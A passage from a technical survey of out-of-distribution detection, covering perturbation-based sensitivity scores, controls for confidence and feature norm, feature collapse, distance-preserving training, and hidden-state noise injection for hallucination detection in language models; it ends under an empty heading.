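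In a second experiment, Dietterich and Guyer used PASCAL, a dataset in which each object has an outline. They trained a classifier on eight of its classes and held out seven others as new. To identify features that respond to the object and not the background, they blurred the objects in images of the known classes and recorded which features weakened. Then, for 857 images of new classes, they compared each feature's contribution to the maximum logit with its average contribution for the known classes. Features that normally respond to the object and support the predicted class accounted for almost all the variation in the maximum logit.

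In the image with the lowest maximum logit, these features accounted for 6.23 of a shortfall of about 7.53. But in the OOD images with the highest maximum logits, the same features were more active than they usually are for known classes. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls the resulting mistakes a "familiarity trap", in which the classifier confidently confuses a new class with a similar known one.

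If the hypothesis is right, missing features could make an OOD input look fragile on one sensitivity score and stable on another. An input with few active features has a small lead, which a perturbation can easily erase. But it may also have few active ReLU units to pass the perturbation on, which would make the raw response small.

More recent networks don't fit the claim that OOD features are smaller. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, compared feature norms for a range of ImageNet classifiers, with and without additional pretraining. Natural images of new classes often had larger norms than ImageNet images, while artificial images such as noise tended to have smaller ones. Müller and Hein suggest that earlier evidence for smaller OOD norms came mostly from simple networks and unusually long training. For these classifiers, GradNorm's norm factor would make natural OOD images harder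 to detect, because it treats larger features as evidence that an input is in-distribution.

They also tested the effect of the norm directly. With a SwinV2 image transformer, they multiplied the features of every OOD image by the same number, which changes only their norm, not their direction. They left the ID images alone and applied the ordinary Mahalanobis distance. The detector made no mistakes at its usual threshold when they doubled the OOD features, but it accepted every OOD image as ID when they halved them.

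They fix this by scaling every feature vector to length one before computing the distance. This lowered the average FPR95 of Mahalanobis distance from 42.5% to 34.9% across 44 ImageNet classifiers and five OOD datasets, and it helped on 41 of the classifiers. Two of the three exceptions were transformers whose feature norms already varied little. Feature norm can therefore hide a useful signal as well as be mistaken for one, and removing its influence may improve a sensitivity score.

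### A procedure for separating the three

The following controls test whether a sensitivity score provides information beyond confidence and feature norm. They follow from the formulas and experiments above and are not a published protocol.

1. **Report the simple scores.** On the same inputs, compute the AUROC of confidence alone and of feature norm alone.
2. **Compare inputs of equal confidence.** Sort the inputs into narrow bins by confidence, and compute the sensitivity score's AUROC within each bin. Do the same with feature norm.
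3. **Fit a combined model.** Predict whether an input is OOD from confidence and feature norm together, then add sensitivity and see whether the predictions improve on new data.
4. **Replace the direction.** If the method perturbs in a chosen direction, repeat it with random directions of equal length.

If feature norm has an AUROC of 30% in step 1, the fair baseline is 70%, because the score's sign can be reversed. Step 1 should also report a separate result for each OOD dataset. On a network where natural OOD images have larger features than ID images and noise images have smaller ones, a pooled AUROC could be close to 50% even though the norm strongly separates each group from ID images.

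If the sensitivity score contains another simple quantity, that quantity should be a baseline too. For CAPS, this means the predicted logit.

In step 2, the bins should be based on log-odds, not probability. A probability bin from 0.99 to 1 includes inputs at 0.99 and at 0.999999. By the formula of Novak and colleagues, saturation alone makes their Jacobian norms differ by a factor of about 10,000. A score could then get a good AUROC inside the bin just by ranking the inputs by confidence.

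### The confidence control on invented numbers

Suppose a test set has 1,000 ID and 1,000 OOD inputs. For simplicity, confidence is either high or low, and the response to the perturbation is either strong or weak. The table shows how many inputs in each group respond strongly under two invented sensitivity scores.

| Group | Number of inputs | Strong responses, score X | Strong responses, score Y |
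|---|---|---|---|
| ID, high confidence | 800 | 80 (10%) | 160 (20%) |
| OOD, high confidence | 300 | 30 (10%) | 170 (57%) |
| ID, low confidence | 200 | 160 (80%) | 80 (40%) |
| OOD, low confidence | 700 | 560 (80%) | 420 (60%) |

Under both scores, 240 of the 1,000 ID inputs and 590 of the 1,000 OOD inputs respond strongly. Each score has only two possible values and tied pairs count as half, so AUROC is 50% plus half the difference between the OOD and ID shares. Both scores therefore have an AUROC of 67.5% and look equally good without the control.

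Scores X and Y behave differently when inputs are binned by confidence. With score X, 10% of high-confidence inputs and 80% of low-confidence inputs respond strongly, whether they are ID or OOD, so its AUROC is 50% within each bin. Score X separates ID from OOD inputs overall only because OOD inputs have low confidence more often. Score Y has an AUROC of 68.3% among high-confidence inputs and 60% among low-confidence ones.

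Confidence alone has an AUROC of 75% on this test set, which is higher than that of either sensitivity score alone. We can also rank the inputs by confidence and sensitivity together, ordering the four combinations by how common OOD inputs are in each. Adding score X to confidence leaves the AUROC at 75%, while adding score Y raises it to 80.8%. Score Y is therefore worth using with confidence, although comparing the individual AUROCs would suggest discarding both scores.

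The high-confidence bin matters most because it contains the OOD inputs that confidence misses. The direction of the result also matters, because Liang and colleagues noted that ID images tended to have larger gradients than OOD images at equal confidence. A score that treats a strong response as a sign of an OOD input would then have an AUROC below 50% inside the bins, even if its overall AUROC were high.

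### The combined model and the random directions

Binning by confidence and feature norm at once quickly leaves too few inputs in each bin. A logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds that an input is OOD, can account for both without bins:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{OOD})}{P(\text{ID})} = a + f(\ell) + g(\log\|h\|) + c\,\log s$$

Here $\ell$ is the log-odds of the predicted class, $\|h\|$ is the feature norm, and $s$ is the sensitivity score. The comparison model leaves out the last term.

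The functions $f$ and $g$ should be flexible curves, not straight lines. With ten classes, the Jacobian norm is almost flat up to a confidence of 0.5 and then falls steeply. A straight line can't reproduce that shape, so a sensitivity score that depended only on confidence would still seem to improve the model, merely because it would correct the shape of the confidence term.

The size of the improvement on unseen inputs is more informative than whether $c$ differs from zero. With tens of thousands of images, even a negligible effect can be statistically significant. The test should also include OOD datasets that the regression was not fitted on, because the relationship between norm and familiarity can reverse between datasets.

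For feature norm, Müller and Hein's experiment suggests a more direct control. We can scale every representation to the same length before perturbing it, then recompute the sensitivity score. If the AUROC drops to chance, the score depended on differences in norm, whereas if it rises, those differences were obscuring a useful signal. In a network with biases, rescaling can also change the predictions, so we should check that accuracy on ID inputs stays about the same.

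The random-direction control tests whether a carefully chosen direction matters. It needs more than one random vector, because some will do well by luck. If a concept vector reaches an AUROC of 85% and 20 random vectors range from 79% to 86%, there is little evidence that the concept matters.

Vectors of equal length can, however, change the logits by very different amounts. In a space with 512 dimensions, a random vector typically has about 4% of its length along any given direction, so a vector that points along the weights of the predicted class will change that class's logit about 23 times as much as a typical random vector of the same length. The chosen direction might then outperform the random ones simply because it changes the logit more. A second comparison should scale the random vectors until they change the logits of ID inputs by the same average amount as the chosen vector.

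For a method based on class concepts, another useful comparison is the concept vector of a different class. It comes from the same procedure and has similar statistics, but represents the wrong class. If it works just as well, the score doesn't depend on the concept of the predicted class.

A perturbation direction can outperform random directions and still only reflect confidence or feature size. In TULiP, moving the weights in the direction of training was far more informative than random noise, but possibly because it measured the size of the logits. A chosen direction therefore has to beat random directions of equal strength and also improve a model that already includes confidence and feature norm.

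## Inputs on which the score fails

A sensitivity score can pass every control for confidence and feature norm and still fail on particular kinds of input. If a large response is taken as a sign of an OOD input, the score misses OOD inputs whose predictions are stable and wrongly flags ID inputs whose predictions are fragile. Both errors happen with ordinary inputs, and anyone who optimises an input against a detector can usually cause either one deliberately. In *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) showed that such attacks work with small changes to images.

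### Feature collapse

Feature collapse occurs when a layer gives an OOD input the same vector as an ID input, and no score computed after that layer can separate the two. Random noise doesn't help, because both inputs then have the same distribution of responses. Confidence, energy and Mahalanobis distance at that layer fail for the same reason.

The two vectors don't have to be identical. Let $g$ be the part of the network after the perturbation, and let $r(h) = g(h+\delta) - g(h)$ be the response. If $g$ can stretch distances by at most a factor $L$, and the two vectors are a distance $\eta$ apart, the triangle inequality gives

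$$\|r(h_{\text{OOD}}) - r(h_{\text{ID}})\| \le 2L\eta$$

With $L = 3$ and $\eta = 0.01$, the responses can differ by at most 0.06, whatever the perturbation.

In *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020), Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues named feature collapse and used a toy problem to explain why training allows it. Each input has two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both usually within a few units of zero, and the label depends only on the sign of $x_1$. The best classifier ignores $x_2$, so it makes the same prediction for (1, 1000) as for (1, 0), even though no training example was close to (1, 1000).

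Whether this is a mistake depends on what $x_2$ means, so it cannot be determined from the training data. A value of 1000 should raise an alarm if $x_2$ is a medical measurement, but the classifier is right to ignore it if $x_2$ is the temperature on a distant planet.

Some training objectives even reward feature collapse, in which the network maps OOD inputs to features close to those of the training data. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) argues this for models that apply a Gaussian process to a neural network's features. A Gaussian process is a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. In these models it measures that distance only in feature space, so it is confident about the collapsed OOD inputs.

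Comparing layers is a simple way to look for collapse. If nearest-neighbour distance separates a set of OOD inputs from ID inputs at an early layer but not at the perturbed layer, the network has lost the difference somewhere in between, and perturbing the earlier layer may help. If no layer separates them, only training the network differently can help.

### Training a network to preserve distances

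Several methods try to prevent collapse by training the encoder to keep different inputs apart. The method of van Amersfoort and colleagues, Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification (DUQ), also replaces the softmax layer. It keeps a centre $e_c$ for each class and measures how close the input's features $f(x)$ come to it:

$$K_c = \exp\left(-\frac{\|W_c f(x) - e_c\|^2}{2n\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $W_c$ is a weight matrix for the class, $n$ is the length of $e_c$, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly $K_c$ falls with distance. DUQ predicts the class with the largest $K_c$. If even that value is small, the input is far from every class and probably OOD.

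This output layer can't undo a collapse in the encoder, so DUQ adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\lambda\left(\Big\|\nabla_x \sum_c K_c\Big\|^2 - 1\right)^2$$

The penalty is "two-sided", meaning it grows when the gradient's length is above or below 1. A one-sided penalty would only limit how steep the function is, so a constant function, which maps every input to the same output, would satisfy it.

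The table gives AUROC in percent for networks trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers from SVHN as the OOD inputs.

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| DUQ without the penalty | 86.1 |
| One ordinary softmax network | 90.6 |
| DUQ with the penalty | 92.7 |
| Ensemble of five softmax networks | 93.3 |

The penalty made a large difference here but lowered accuracy by one point. It had little effect when FashionMNIST clothing images were the ID data and MNIST digits were the OOD data. The lightest penalty raised AUROC from 94.8% to 95.5%, and stronger ones left it unchanged or lowered it.

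It isn't clear why the penalty works. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation speculative, because the penalty controls the length of a single gradient and has no effect on directions at right angles to it. In the toy problem, a function whose gradient is (1, 0) satisfies the penalty exactly and still ignores $x_2$. A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values, so one sensitive direction leaves 3,071 others in which the network can collapse.

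Two later methods, SNGP and Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), use spectral normalisation instead, which divides each weight matrix by the most it can stretch any vector and so limits the stretching. This also prevents collapse in a network with residual connections. A residual block outputs $x + g(x)$. If $g$ shrinks every distance to at most a fraction $c < 1$ of its original length, then for any two inputs

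$$(1-c)\,\|x-y\| \le \|(x+g(x)) - (y+g(y))\| \le (1+c)\,\|x-y\|$$

The left side guarantees that the block keeps different inputs apart, but the guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With $c = 0.5$ and 16 blocks, the lower factor is $0.5^{16}$, or about 0.000015, so the distance between two inputs can still shrink almost to zero. Also, no continuous function can map 3,072 pixel values to 512 features without sending some different inputs to the same point.

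SNGP replaces the softmax layer with an approximate Gaussian process. DDU keeps the softmax layer and, after training, fits a Gaussian distribution to each class's features. According to *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty methods, DDU treats low density under these Gaussians as a sign of an unfamiliar input and measures ambiguity by the entropy of the softmax output. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) claims that DDU matches an ensemble and beats both DUQ and SNGP on several OOD benchmarks.

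None of these methods perturbs anything at test time, and distance-preserving training could hurt a sensitivity score. The off-manifold argument depends on the network being flat around the training data, while the two-sided penalty pushes the gradient norm there up toward 1. OOD inputs would still have distinct representations, but the difference in steepness between the regions around them and around the training data might shrink. This inference from the penalty's formula needs to be tested experimentally.

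### How the distance-preserving methods held up

DUQ was hard to train on larger problems. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that it did not reach reasonable quality on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, and attributes this to the gradient penalty. After switching to spectral normalisation and tuning carefully, the same team got an AUROC of 88.7% from DUQ with SVHN as the OOD set, compared with 82.9% for an ensemble. But DUQ's result varied by 6.3 points between runs, while DDU reached 89.6% and varied by 1.6.

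Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, also couldn't train DUQ on CIFAR-100, but they attribute this to the class centres becoming noisy when there are many classes. Their main test was whether the methods could separate correct predictions from incorrect ones on images with blur, noise and other corruptions. The table gives AUROC in percent for this task.

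| Score | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 78.2 | 76.2 |
| MC-dropout | 86.6 | 81.8 |
| Ensemble | 85.0 | 82.4 |
| SNGP | 83.3 | 78.8 |
| DUQ | 77.3 | Did not converge |
| DDU | 67.3 | 63.5 |

Methods such as DDU and SNGP were competitive at detecting OOD inputs, but DDU was much worse than plain softmax entropy at separating wrong predictions from right ones. On images of simulated street scenes under changing light and rain, its AUROC fell to 46.7%, so wrong predictions tended to score as slightly safer than right ones. Postels and colleagues write that SNGP was the only one of these methods that consistently beat softmax entropy, but on the street scenes its AUROC was 85.3%, compared with 85.4% for softmax entropy.

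Finding errors and finding OOD inputs are different tasks, so these results don't show that distance-preserving training fails to prevent collapse. A more direct problem is that stronger regularisation did not reliably improve results. When Postels and colleagues varied the strength of DUQ's penalty and tested on rotated digits, a stronger penalty correlated with a worse ranking of errors (−0.83). For the distance-preserving methods, they also found no strong link between regularisation strength and OOD detection. They suspect that pixel distance is the wrong thing to preserve. Shifting a photograph sideways by a few pixels can change almost every pixel value without changing what it shows.

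In Ray (2026), *Don't Collapse Your Features*, a loss that tightens clusters by pulling each class towards its centre improved accuracy but lowered average AUROC from 94.8% to 93.7%. The drop fits the theory but is small. The detector also learned from some SVHN images before Ray tested it on others, so the result is weak evidence about unknown OOD inputs.

### Inputs far from the data in a ReLU network

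An input can also keep a perfectly distinct representation and still get a stable, confident prediction. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this happens along almost every straight line out from the origin. If we multiply an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$, the confidence at $\alpha x$ tends to 1. The proof has three steps:

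1. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear (up to a constant) inside each one. The regions are convex, so a line that leaves a region can't return to it, and from some point on it stays in a single region.
2. In that last region, each logit is a straight-line function of $\alpha$.
3. The logit with the steepest slope pulls ahead of all the others, and its lead grows without limit.

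The theorem assumes that no two classes have identical slopes in any region, which would be very unusual in a trained network.

Suppose $x$ has length 1 and, in the last region, the cat logit is $0.3\alpha + 1$ and the dog logit is $0.1\alpha + 2$. The lead of "cat" over "dog" is then $0.2\alpha - 1$. The table shows what happens when a perturbation moves the input one unit towards the origin.

| $\alpha$ | Lead | Confidence | Change in lead | Drop in confidence | Push needed to erase the lead |
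|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.73 | −0.2 | 0.041 | 5 |
| 20 | 3 | 0.953 | −0.2 | 0.0099 | 15 |
| 50 | 9 | 0.99988 | −0.2 | 0.000027 | 45 |
| 100 | 19 | 0.999999994 | −0.2 | 0.0000000012 | 95 |

The further an input is from the training data, the more stable its prediction appears. Perturbing a distant input barely lowers the confidence because the softmax is saturated. Measuring logits instead doesn't solve the problem, because a perturbation changes the top logit's lead over the runner-up by the same amount at every distance. Scores based on label changes, or on the size of the perturbation needed to eliminate that lead, rate the most distant input as the most familiar.

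Noise in a hidden layer has the same weakness. Far out along the line, the inputs to most ReLU units are so large that noise of a fixed size no longer switches the units on or off. The rest of the network then acts like a linear layer, so the noise shifts the logits by the same amount for every input that far out. If the noise instead grows with the feature norm, it grows together with the top logit's lead, and the share of label changes settles at a value that depends on the line's direction, not on distance.

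Pixel values are limited, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise images until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a digit classifier, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN. After they clipped such images back to valid pixel values, confidence was still above 95% for at least 98.7% of them on each of the four networks. Multiplying a noise image by eight and then clipping it sets most pixels to their maximum value, so a nearly white image can be enough to produce high confidence.

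The theorem doesn't cover modern transformers because they apply LayerNorm before the final layer. This bounds the logits, so confidence can't come arbitrarily close to 1, though it can still be very high.

Temperature scaling doesn't help, because the lead grows without limit and dividing it by 1,000 only delays the effect. Hein and colleagues tried to fix the problem during training with ACET, which penalises high confidence on noise images and on the nearby images that the model classifies most confidently. The table shows how well confidence then detected OOD inputs for CIFAR-10 (AUROC in percent).

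| OOD images | Normal training | ACET |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 82.7 | 100.0 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 3.5 | 99.9 |
| SVHN house numbers | 85.0 | 98.1 |
| LSUN classrooms | 87.2 | 85.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.6 | 85.2 |

ACET works very well on noise and house numbers, but it doesn't help with photographs of other objects and scenes. It also doesn't remove the underlying problem. The median factor needed for 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 but stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100.

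A different output layer behaves better in theory. Hein and colleagues also proved that a radial basis function network, which scores an input by its distance to stored points, gives every class nearly equal probability far from the training data. DUQ measures this distance in learned features, so it can reject out-of-distribution inputs unless the encoder maps them close to the stored points.

For an existing classifier, a detector could flag any input whose feature norm is far outside the in-distribution range. This safeguard takes little compute and relies on the norm usually continuing to grow along the line. Scaling features to length one, as the nearest-neighbour baseline does, removes this signal.

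### Near-OOD inputs with familiar features

A near-OOD input can get a stable prediction because it has most of the features of its predicted class. A fox shown to the cat-dog classifier has fur, pointed ears and a muzzle. The classifier may predict "dog" by a wide margin, and a perturbation that adds dog features may barely change the prediction because the fox already has most of them.

Many detectors rely on differences that hold only on average. *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector* (2023) reports that features of in-distribution (ID) CIFAR-10 images tend to lie further from the decision boundaries than features of out-of-distribution (OOD) SVHN images. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (2023) finds that ID features cluster near the weight vector of their predicted class, while OOD features lie away from it. An OOD image of a fox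 would be an exception to both patterns if its features lay deep inside the "dog" region.

The representation may still distinguish the fox from a dog. Suppose a third feature responds to bushy tails, but the final layer gives it zero weight because it never helped separate cats from dogs. A dog with features (2, 1, 0) and a fox with features (2, 1, 3) then get identical logits, and any fixed perturbation of those features changes both sets of logits in the same way.

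Ordinary classifiers can fail in the same way as this example. A final layer with 512 features and ten classes has a null space of at least 502 dimensions, and moving the features within it doesn't change any logit. *FEVER-OOD* (2024) points out that an ID and an OOD input that differ only in this space get the same energy score, and proposes using fewer features to make the space smaller. A distance measured on the features can still detect the difference, so if a near-OOD input passes the sensitivity score but lies far from its neighbours, the null space is probably the reason. If distance fails too, the problem is closer to feature collapse.

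Using an earlier layer is less promising for near-OOD inputs than it is for collapse. *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2020) reports that a network trained on ImageNet's dog breeds gave similar early-layer scores to dogs and to other ImageNet pictures, and only the later layers separated them. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the scores differed at every layer. Early layers mostly respond to textures and other simple patterns, which near-OOD images share with the training data.

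### OOD features that gather near one point

Huang and colleagues found that, in their networks, OOD features gathered near one point, $F^*$, while ID features lay further out. They call this point the feature space singularity and use the distance from it as a score, with a large distance indicating an ID input. This arrangement differs from the one assumed in the off-manifold argument, where each class occupies a small region and OOD inputs are scattered everywhere else.

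They explain the pattern by how features move during training. Before training, a randomly initialised network maps nearly all inputs close to the same point. Each training step then moves the features $F(x)$ of any input, including inputs outside the training set, according to

$$\frac{dF(x)}{dt} = -\sum_m \Theta(x, x_m)\,\partial_m \mathcal{L}$$

The sum runs over the training examples $x_m$. $\partial_m \mathcal{L}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that example's features, and $\Theta(x, x_m)$ measures how similarly $x$ and $x_m$ depend on the network's weights. The features of an input that resembles the training data in this sense move far from their starting point, while those of an input that resembles none of it stay close. Huang and colleagues estimate $F^*$ by averaging the features of random noise images.

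In 2020 tests by Huang and colleagues, with SVHN as OOD for CIFAR-10, the score reached an AUROC of 99.5%, against 99.1% for Mahalanobis distance and 89.9% for MSP. For a network trained on celebrity photographs from the web, with lower-quality video stills as OOD, the values were 86.7%, 82.5% and 60.0%. However, they tuned the weight given to each layer on 1,000 ID and 1,000 OOD images from each pair of datasets, so these figures are probably higher than a user would get on unknown inputs.

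The OOD inputs land near each other and not on top of ID inputs, so this clustering is not feature collapse, and distance scores can work very well. A sensitivity score is less predictable. All the OOD inputs near $F^*$ respond to a given perturbation in nearly the same way, by the bound given earlier for nearly identical vectors. Whether they respond more or less than ID inputs then depends on how steep the rest of the network is around that single point, and the off-manifold argument gives no reason to expect it to be steep there. A flat region around $F^*$ would be consistent with the weak response of CIFAR-100 networks to MNIST digits, on which PRO did worse than plain confidence.

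We can test for this failure with little compute and no OOD dataset. We feed the network random noise images, perturb their representations, and compare how much the predictions change with how much they change for ID inputs. If they change less for the noise images, the score will probably have the wrong sign for any OOD inputs whose representations lie in the same region.

The test won't cover every OOD input. Huang and colleagues limit their claim to inputs of bounded size, because the features of the far inputs studied by Hein and colleagues move away from $F^*$ as the inputs grow. The networks tested are also old. Müller and Hein found in 2025 that, in newer classifiers, natural OOD images often have larger feature norms than ID images, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that OOD features barely move from their starting point.

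### Ambiguous and rare ID inputs

False alarms are most predictable for ID inputs near a decision boundary. Suppose a handwritten digit looks like both a 3 and an 8, and "3" leads by 0.5. If the lead has a gradient of length 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, about 16% of noisy copies change label. The same noise would almost never change the label of the far input at $\alpha = 100$ in the earlier example. A detector based on label changes would therefore reject the ID digit and accept the far input, which resembles nothing in the training data.

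Distance scores can also confuse ambiguous inputs with unfamiliar ones. When van Amersfoort and colleagues trained DUQ on two overlapping classes, its uncertainty rose in the overlap, even though there was plenty of training data there. They had no formal way to separate this ambiguity from unfamiliarity. DDU reports density and entropy as two separate numbers, and a sensitivity score can be reported alongside a distance score in the same way. An input with a fragile prediction but ordinary distances to its neighbours is probably ambiguous, and a person can still choose between the two candidate labels. If the distances are unusual too, the input is more likely to be OOD.

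Rare kinds of ID input are harder to recognise as ID because they may resemble OOD inputs on both measures. If a classifier is trained on thousands of cats but only a few hairless ones, training does little to flatten its output around the hairless ones. The formula for feature movement also suggests that a rare input moves less far from $F^*$, because it has few similar training examples to pull it away.

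There is little direct evidence on rare subgroups. The closest comes from the face network of Huang and colleagues, where low-quality faces scored between non-faces and high-quality faces. A threshold strict enough to remove all the non-faces would also remove some real faces. The overall false-alarm rate can hide this problem, so the rate has to be measured separately for each subgroup. If hairless cats make up 1% of ID inputs and the detector rejects all of them, the overall rate rises by only one percentage point.

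### Shifted inputs that the model still classifies correctly

The definition of OOD determines whether flagging a change of camera, lighting or style is a false alarm. Huang and colleagues count blurred and corrupted images as OOD, so detecting these images improves their results, but OpenOOD v1.5 would count the same detections as false alarms.

Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* that such alarms often occurred on correctly classified radar images. They trained classifiers to recognise ten kinds of object in simulated radar images, adding strong random noise to the images so that the classifiers would also work on real ones. Their detector flagged an image if its distance to the nearest training representation exceeded that of 99% of the noisy training images. The table gives the range over four of their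 networks.

| Test images | Flagged as OOD | All images classified correctly | Flagged images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise | 1–2% | 94–96% | 69–83% |
| Simulated, without noise | 48–92% | 91–99% | 92–98% |
| Real, similar viewing angle | 16–32% | 69–87% | 52–78% |
| Real, much higher viewing angle | 82–96% | 26–81% | 25–80% |

The detector flagged about half or more of the clean simulated images, although the networks classified nearly all of them correctly. Rainey and colleagues call such images "in-task" but out-of-distribution. One network classified 92% of the flagged images correctly, compared with 83% of the accepted ones. The detector flagged far fewer of the real images at a similar angle, but the networks misclassified many more of them, so the share of flagged images was a poor guide to which dataset would produce more errors.

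The score still had some use. On the real images at a similar angle, all four networks were between 10 and 24 percentage points less accurate when the image was flagged. The detector also flagged every image in a set of ordinary photographs and a set of pure noise, none of which belonged to any of the ten classes.

These results come from nearest-neighbour distance, and a sensitivity score might behave differently. A network trained on very noisy images has learned to ignore noise, so its predictions on clean images may well be stable. A score based on random noise might therefore accept those images. Rainey and colleagues did not test this. The same stability could make the network less responsive to unfamiliar objects, so an experiment would have to include new classes as well as clean images of the known ones.

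## Using hidden-state noise on language models

A language model works like a classifier at each step. It gives every token in its vocabulary a logit, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. An answer can take hundreds of these steps, so there is no single predicted class whose logit a detector could track. Noise acts at every token, and one changed token can change everything after it, because the model's output is fed back in as input. Two answers can also mean the same thing even if every word is different.

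Researchers mostly add noise to language models to find hallucinations, which are plausible but wrong answers. A model can get an in-distribution question wrong, so most of this work tests error detection, not OOD detection. In this section, AUROC is the probability that a random wrong answer gets a higher score than a random right one.

### Noise injection for detecting hallucinations

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*, add noise to the MLP blocks, the small fully connected networks inside each transformer layer. Each block adds its output to the residual stream, the running sum that all layers read and write. The method has four steps:

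1. Draw a noise vector whose entries are uniform between 0 and $\alpha$.
2. Generate an answer, adding this same vector to the MLP output at every token, in roughly the top third of the layers. Choose each token at random from the softmax probabilities at temperature 0.5.
3. Repeat with a new noise vector until there are ten answers.
4. Extract the final answer from each text and compute the entropy of the answers' frequencies $p(a)$:

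$$H = -\sum_a p(a)\log p(a)$$

High entropy counts as a sign of hallucination. The table shows four invented sets of ten answers to the question "What is the capital of Australia?", with entropies calculated using natural logarithms.

| Ten answers | Pairs that agree | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Canberra | 45 of 45 | 0 |
| 6 Canberra, 3 Sydney, 1 Melbourne | 18 of 45 | 0.90 |
| 4 Sydney, 3 Canberra, 2 Melbourne, 1 Perth | 10 of 45 | 1.28 |
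| 10 Sydney | 45 of 45 | 0 |

The score ranks the middle two sets sensibly, but it can't distinguish ten correct answers from ten identical wrong ones.

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues justify the noise as a way of sampling different networks. Output $i$ of a linear layer is $\sum_j \theta_{ij}x_j + \gamma_i$, where $\theta_{ij}$ are the weights, $x_j$ the inputs and $\gamma_i$ the bias. Adding $\epsilon_i$ to the output is the same as changing the bias to $\gamma_i + \epsilon_i$. Because the noise vector stays fixed for a whole answer, the same slightly altered network generates all of it. Many such networks might have fitted the training data about equally well, and if they all produce the same answer, the training data presumably determined that answer.

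Noise on the weights has a similar effect. If the same $\epsilon$ is added to all the weights of one output, then

$$\sum_j(\theta_{ij}+\epsilon)x_j + \gamma_i = \sum_j\theta_{ij}x_j + \Big(\gamma_i + \epsilon\sum_j x_j\Big)$$

which is again a change of bias. The size of that change depends on $\sum_j x_j$, so the two kinds of noise match only if this sum is similar for all inputs, as the paper assumes. Otherwise, weight noise also reflects the size of the activations.

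The theory is more a motivation for the method than a proof of it. The noise does not depend on the training data, and Liu, Pourreza and colleagues chose $\alpha$ based on how well the method detected hallucinations on validation questions.

### What noise adds to temperature sampling

Ten answers sampled at temperature 0.5 already vary without noise, and their entropy is the natural baseline. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues compared sampling with and without noise on GSM8K (school math problems), CSQA (multiple-choice common-sense questions) and TriviaQA (factual questions). Each cell gives AUROC in percent, first for sampling alone and then for sampling with noise.

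| Model | GSM8K | CSQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-it | 51.36 / 57.11 | 58.97 / 61.71 | 68.65 / 69.38 |
| Phi-3-mini | 65.86 / 72.51 | 75.05 / 76.60 | 82.00 / 82.02 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 78.06 / 81.26 | 72.96 / 75.01 | 77.59 / 79.42 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 71.56 / 76.14 | 70.59 / 71.56 | 74.03 / 75.05 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 77.20 / 79.25 | 67.55 / 69.10 | 73.39 / 75.10 |

The noise size $\alpha$ ranged from 0.03 to 0.11. Noise helped in every case, by two to seven points on GSM8K but by less than two on TriviaQA. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues suggest that uncertainty builds up over the many steps of a worked solution, whereas trivia answers are short. The models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, so the gains may not carry over to current models.

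Noise appears to do more than make the answers more varied, which a higher temperature would also do. For Llama-2-7B-chat on GSM8K, AUROC without noise levelled off, at 72.43% at a temperature of 0.8 and 72.34% at 1.0. Adding noise of size 0.09 at a temperature of 0.8 raised it to 79.03%. The entropy from noise alone also had a correlation of only 0.58 with the entropy from sampling alone, so the two partly measure different things.

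The exact size of the gain is less certain. The paper's confidence intervals, mostly about half a point either way, come from redrawing ten answers out of 40 for the same questions, so they don't include uncertainty from the choice of questions. The gain also depends on tuning. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, noise raised AUROC on GSM8K from 76.53% to 82.70% with $\alpha$ tuned for that dataset, but only to 79.94% with one relative noise size for all three datasets.

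The definition of a hallucination also complicates the comparison. In the GSM8K case study, a question counts as hallucinated if most of its ten answers are wrong. If at least half are right, the entropy can't exceed 1.50, so any question above that value is a hallucination by definition. This inflates AUROC with and without noise, but noise also changes the answers that determine the labels. Using fixed labels, such as those based on the model's most likely answer without noise, would make the comparison cleaner.

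The layer where noise is added and the noise's distribution seem to matter little. On CSQA, AUROC was 67.55% without noise and between 69.10% and 70.03% with noise in the lower, middle or upper layers, although the lower and middle layers needed smaller noise. (The paper attributes these values to Llama-2-7B-chat, but two of them match its main results for the 13B model.) Uniform and Gaussian noise performed almost equally well. Dropout was more harmful than additive noise. Dropping just 1% of the MLP outputs in the upper layers lowered accuracy from 70.11% to 67.50%, whereas accuracy with additive noise was 70.83%.

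Using the same noise vector in every layer worked better than drawing a new one for each layer, with an AUROC of 82.70% against 80.20%. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues explain that independent noise partly cancels out in the residual stream. But this also makes the total noise weaker. Over nine layers, shared noise adds up to nine times the noise of one layer, while independent noise adds up to only three times, so larger independent noise might do just as well.

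### Plateaus around real activations

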